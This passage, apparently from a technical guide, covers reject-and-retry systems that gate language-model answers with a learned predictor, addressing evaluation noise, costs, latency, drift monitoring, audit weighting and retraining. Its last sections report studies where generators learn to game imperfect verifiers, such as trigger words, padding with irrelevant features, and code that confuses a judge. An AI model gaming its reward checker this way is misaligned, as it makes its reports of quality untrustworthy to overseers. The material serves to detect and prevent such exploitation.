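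If the generator samples its answers, part of the uncertainty in a test result comes from which answers it happened to give. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this usually adds more uncertainty to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval's 164 exercises, with a typical pair of models at 50% accuracy, a difference had to reach about 11 points to be significant when the models answered separate sets of questions once each. Using the same questions for both models lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question lowered it to between 2 and 4. Developers can get a similar benefit by running each complete system several times on every question. They shouldn't lower the sampling temperature for the test, because that would change the system being tested.

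### Counting the full cost

In the example, the retry system returns 8 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If each wrong answer costs $5, this saves $40, so the retry system is worthwhile only if it adds less than $40 to the cost of handling 1,000 questions. The next table uses invented prices for a system that accepts 700 first answers and 80 retries, sends 20 questions to a person and withholds answers to the other 200.

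| Item | Amount per 1,000 questions | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Generator calls | 1,300 at 0.4 cents | $5.20 |
| Predictor calls | 1,300 at 0.05 cents | $0.65 |
| Labels for training and testing | $1,500, spread over 200,000 questions | $7.50 |
| Continuing audit | 10 answers at 50 cents | $5.00 |
| Human answers | 20 at 3 minutes each, $40 an hour | $40.00 |
| Total | | $58.35 |

Model calls make up a tenth of this total. If an update to the generator makes the labels outdated after 50,000 questions, the cost of labeling rises from $7.50 to $30 per 1,000 questions.

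The predictor's share of the computation varies greatly. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a method that generates three candidates and has three judges score each one. The method uses 3.8 times as much computation as a single answer, but the nine judgements account for only 0.8 of the 3.8 because each is at most five tokens long. The proof-step verifier, by contrast, used far more tokens than the solutions it checked.

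Developers should report delay separately, and give the 95th and 99th percentiles as well as the average, because retries delay some users much more than others. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), the system runs a check only when four sampled answers disagree. On school mathematics, the check took 27.8 seconds per checked question, or 7.2 seconds averaged over all questions. About a quarter of questions therefore took roughly 28 seconds longer, and the rest took no extra time. Voting has an advantage in delay because its samples can run in parallel, while a retry has to wait for the previous answer and its score.

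### Failures and their signs in the logs

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting acceptance rate | The share of first answers accepted stays outside its normal range | Check for new kinds of question or a changed model, then grade a sample and reset the threshold |
| Falling accuracy in later rounds | Audits find more wrong answers among those accepted after retries | Recalibrate by round or allow fewer rounds |
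| Rejected answers that were right | Audits find many right first answers, or retries often return to the rejected answer | Lower the threshold or improve the predictor |
| Longer or more assured answers without better accuracy | Length, number of claims or confident wording rises while audited accuracy stays flat | Add padded and overconfident wrong answers to the predictor's training data |
| Predictor never refitted | The generator is newer than the predictor's labels, and scores on stored answers have shifted | Grade new answers, refit the predictor and test again |

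An acceptance rate also varies by chance. With 1,000 requests a day and a true rate of 80%, the daily rate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of 80%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a random half of its test data to set thresholds for a target abstention rate. On the other half, the actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. A larger change that lasts therefore suggests that the questions or the models have changed.

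Developers can test their alarm by comparing two samples from the same unchanged system. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this check and cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. An alarm based on those standard errors would go off too often.

Developers should regularly grade random samples of both accepted and rejected answers. The acceptance rate can stay steady while the predictor accepts more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and only grading can reveal this. The samples should include extra answers from later rounds, since those rounds produce few answers.

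The audit has to weight the two groups by their real sizes. In the first worked example, the gate accepted 71% of the answers. Suppose an audit grades 100 accepted answers and finds 85 right, then grades 100 rejected ones and finds 33 right. The rates are:

β = (0.71 × 0.85) / (0.71 × 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.33) = 0.86

α = (0.71 × 0.15) / (0.71 × 0.15 + 0.29 × 0.67) = 0.35

Pooling the 200 answers without weights would give 0.72 and 0.18, which would make the gate look about twice as good at stopping wrong answers as it is. An audit of this size can detect only large changes, since the 95% margin of error on the 33% figure is about 9 points.

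### Training the generator on accepted answers

The system's accepted answers include wrong answers that the predictor accepted, and these make up a larger share of the answers accepted on a retry than on the first attempt. Accepted answers are convenient as training data because the system already produces them, but training on them means training on these errors too.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied models that repeatedly generate data, keep what a verifier accepts and retrain on it. Filtering helped at first. An image model that started with 500 handwritten digits produced much clearer ones after 40 rounds, while the same model without the filter deteriorated badly.

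Their theory, for linear regression, predicts that these gains eventually stop and may reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. Each round keeps the data that best match the verifier's estimates, so the model moves towards those estimates, including the wrong ones. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model moves but not where it ends up. Experiments with the image model and a small language model that summarised news agreed with the theory. For a reject-and-retry system, this suggests that raising the threshold won't remove errors the predictor consistently rates as correct. Developers should add independently graded answers and keep the audit sample out of the training data.

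### Training the generator against the predictor

Reinforcement learning can use the predictor's verdict as a reward, which directly trains the generator to produce answers that pass. If the predictor's mistakes are random, a right answer receives an average reward of β and a wrong one receives α. The useful signal is the difference, β − α, which is 0.51 for the gate in the first worked example. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy. In one experiment, a model reached 72% on competition mathematics when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors.

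Errors that the generator can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In another experiment in the review, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the false-accept rate fixed and varied the number of questions on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer. Exploitation increased with that number, so α alone isn't enough to tell whether a predictor is safe to train against.

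*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running an exact verifier alongside the imperfect one. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that decided it. The imperfect verifier rewarded explanations that named enough features to determine the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones.

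After 150 steps of training on the imperfect verifier's score, that score averaged 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The model trained on the verifier's score had learned to add irrelevant features, naming eight in one case where three decided the outcome. Its explanations did not become unusually long, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the change. In all ten repeat runs, the true score was lower than with exact training, by varying amounts. An imperfect language model judge did no harm in the same setting, so a learned verifier doesn't always cause this problem.

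Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The exploited verifier did so 21% of the time. Developers can run a similar test by pairing good answers with padded, overconfident or empty ones. During training, they can compare the predictor's reward with an independent grader's. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did this with 1,000 questions at each checkpoint and found that the generator had learned to exploit a fine-tuned verifier, which could be fooled by single symbols and gibberish, among other things.

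Another useful measure is the share of newly rewarded content that an independent grader rejects. Gupta and Joshi report in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions with a strong verifier, but rose from 39% to 65% with a weak one.

Extra checks can stop a known exploit. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code that confused the judge, and a style check prevented this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that an audit-based correction could make correctness rise again. But a new check may have its own weaknesses. The safest design uses one predictor as the training reward and a separately trained one as the gate. The gate is then refitted on graded answers from the new generator before release.
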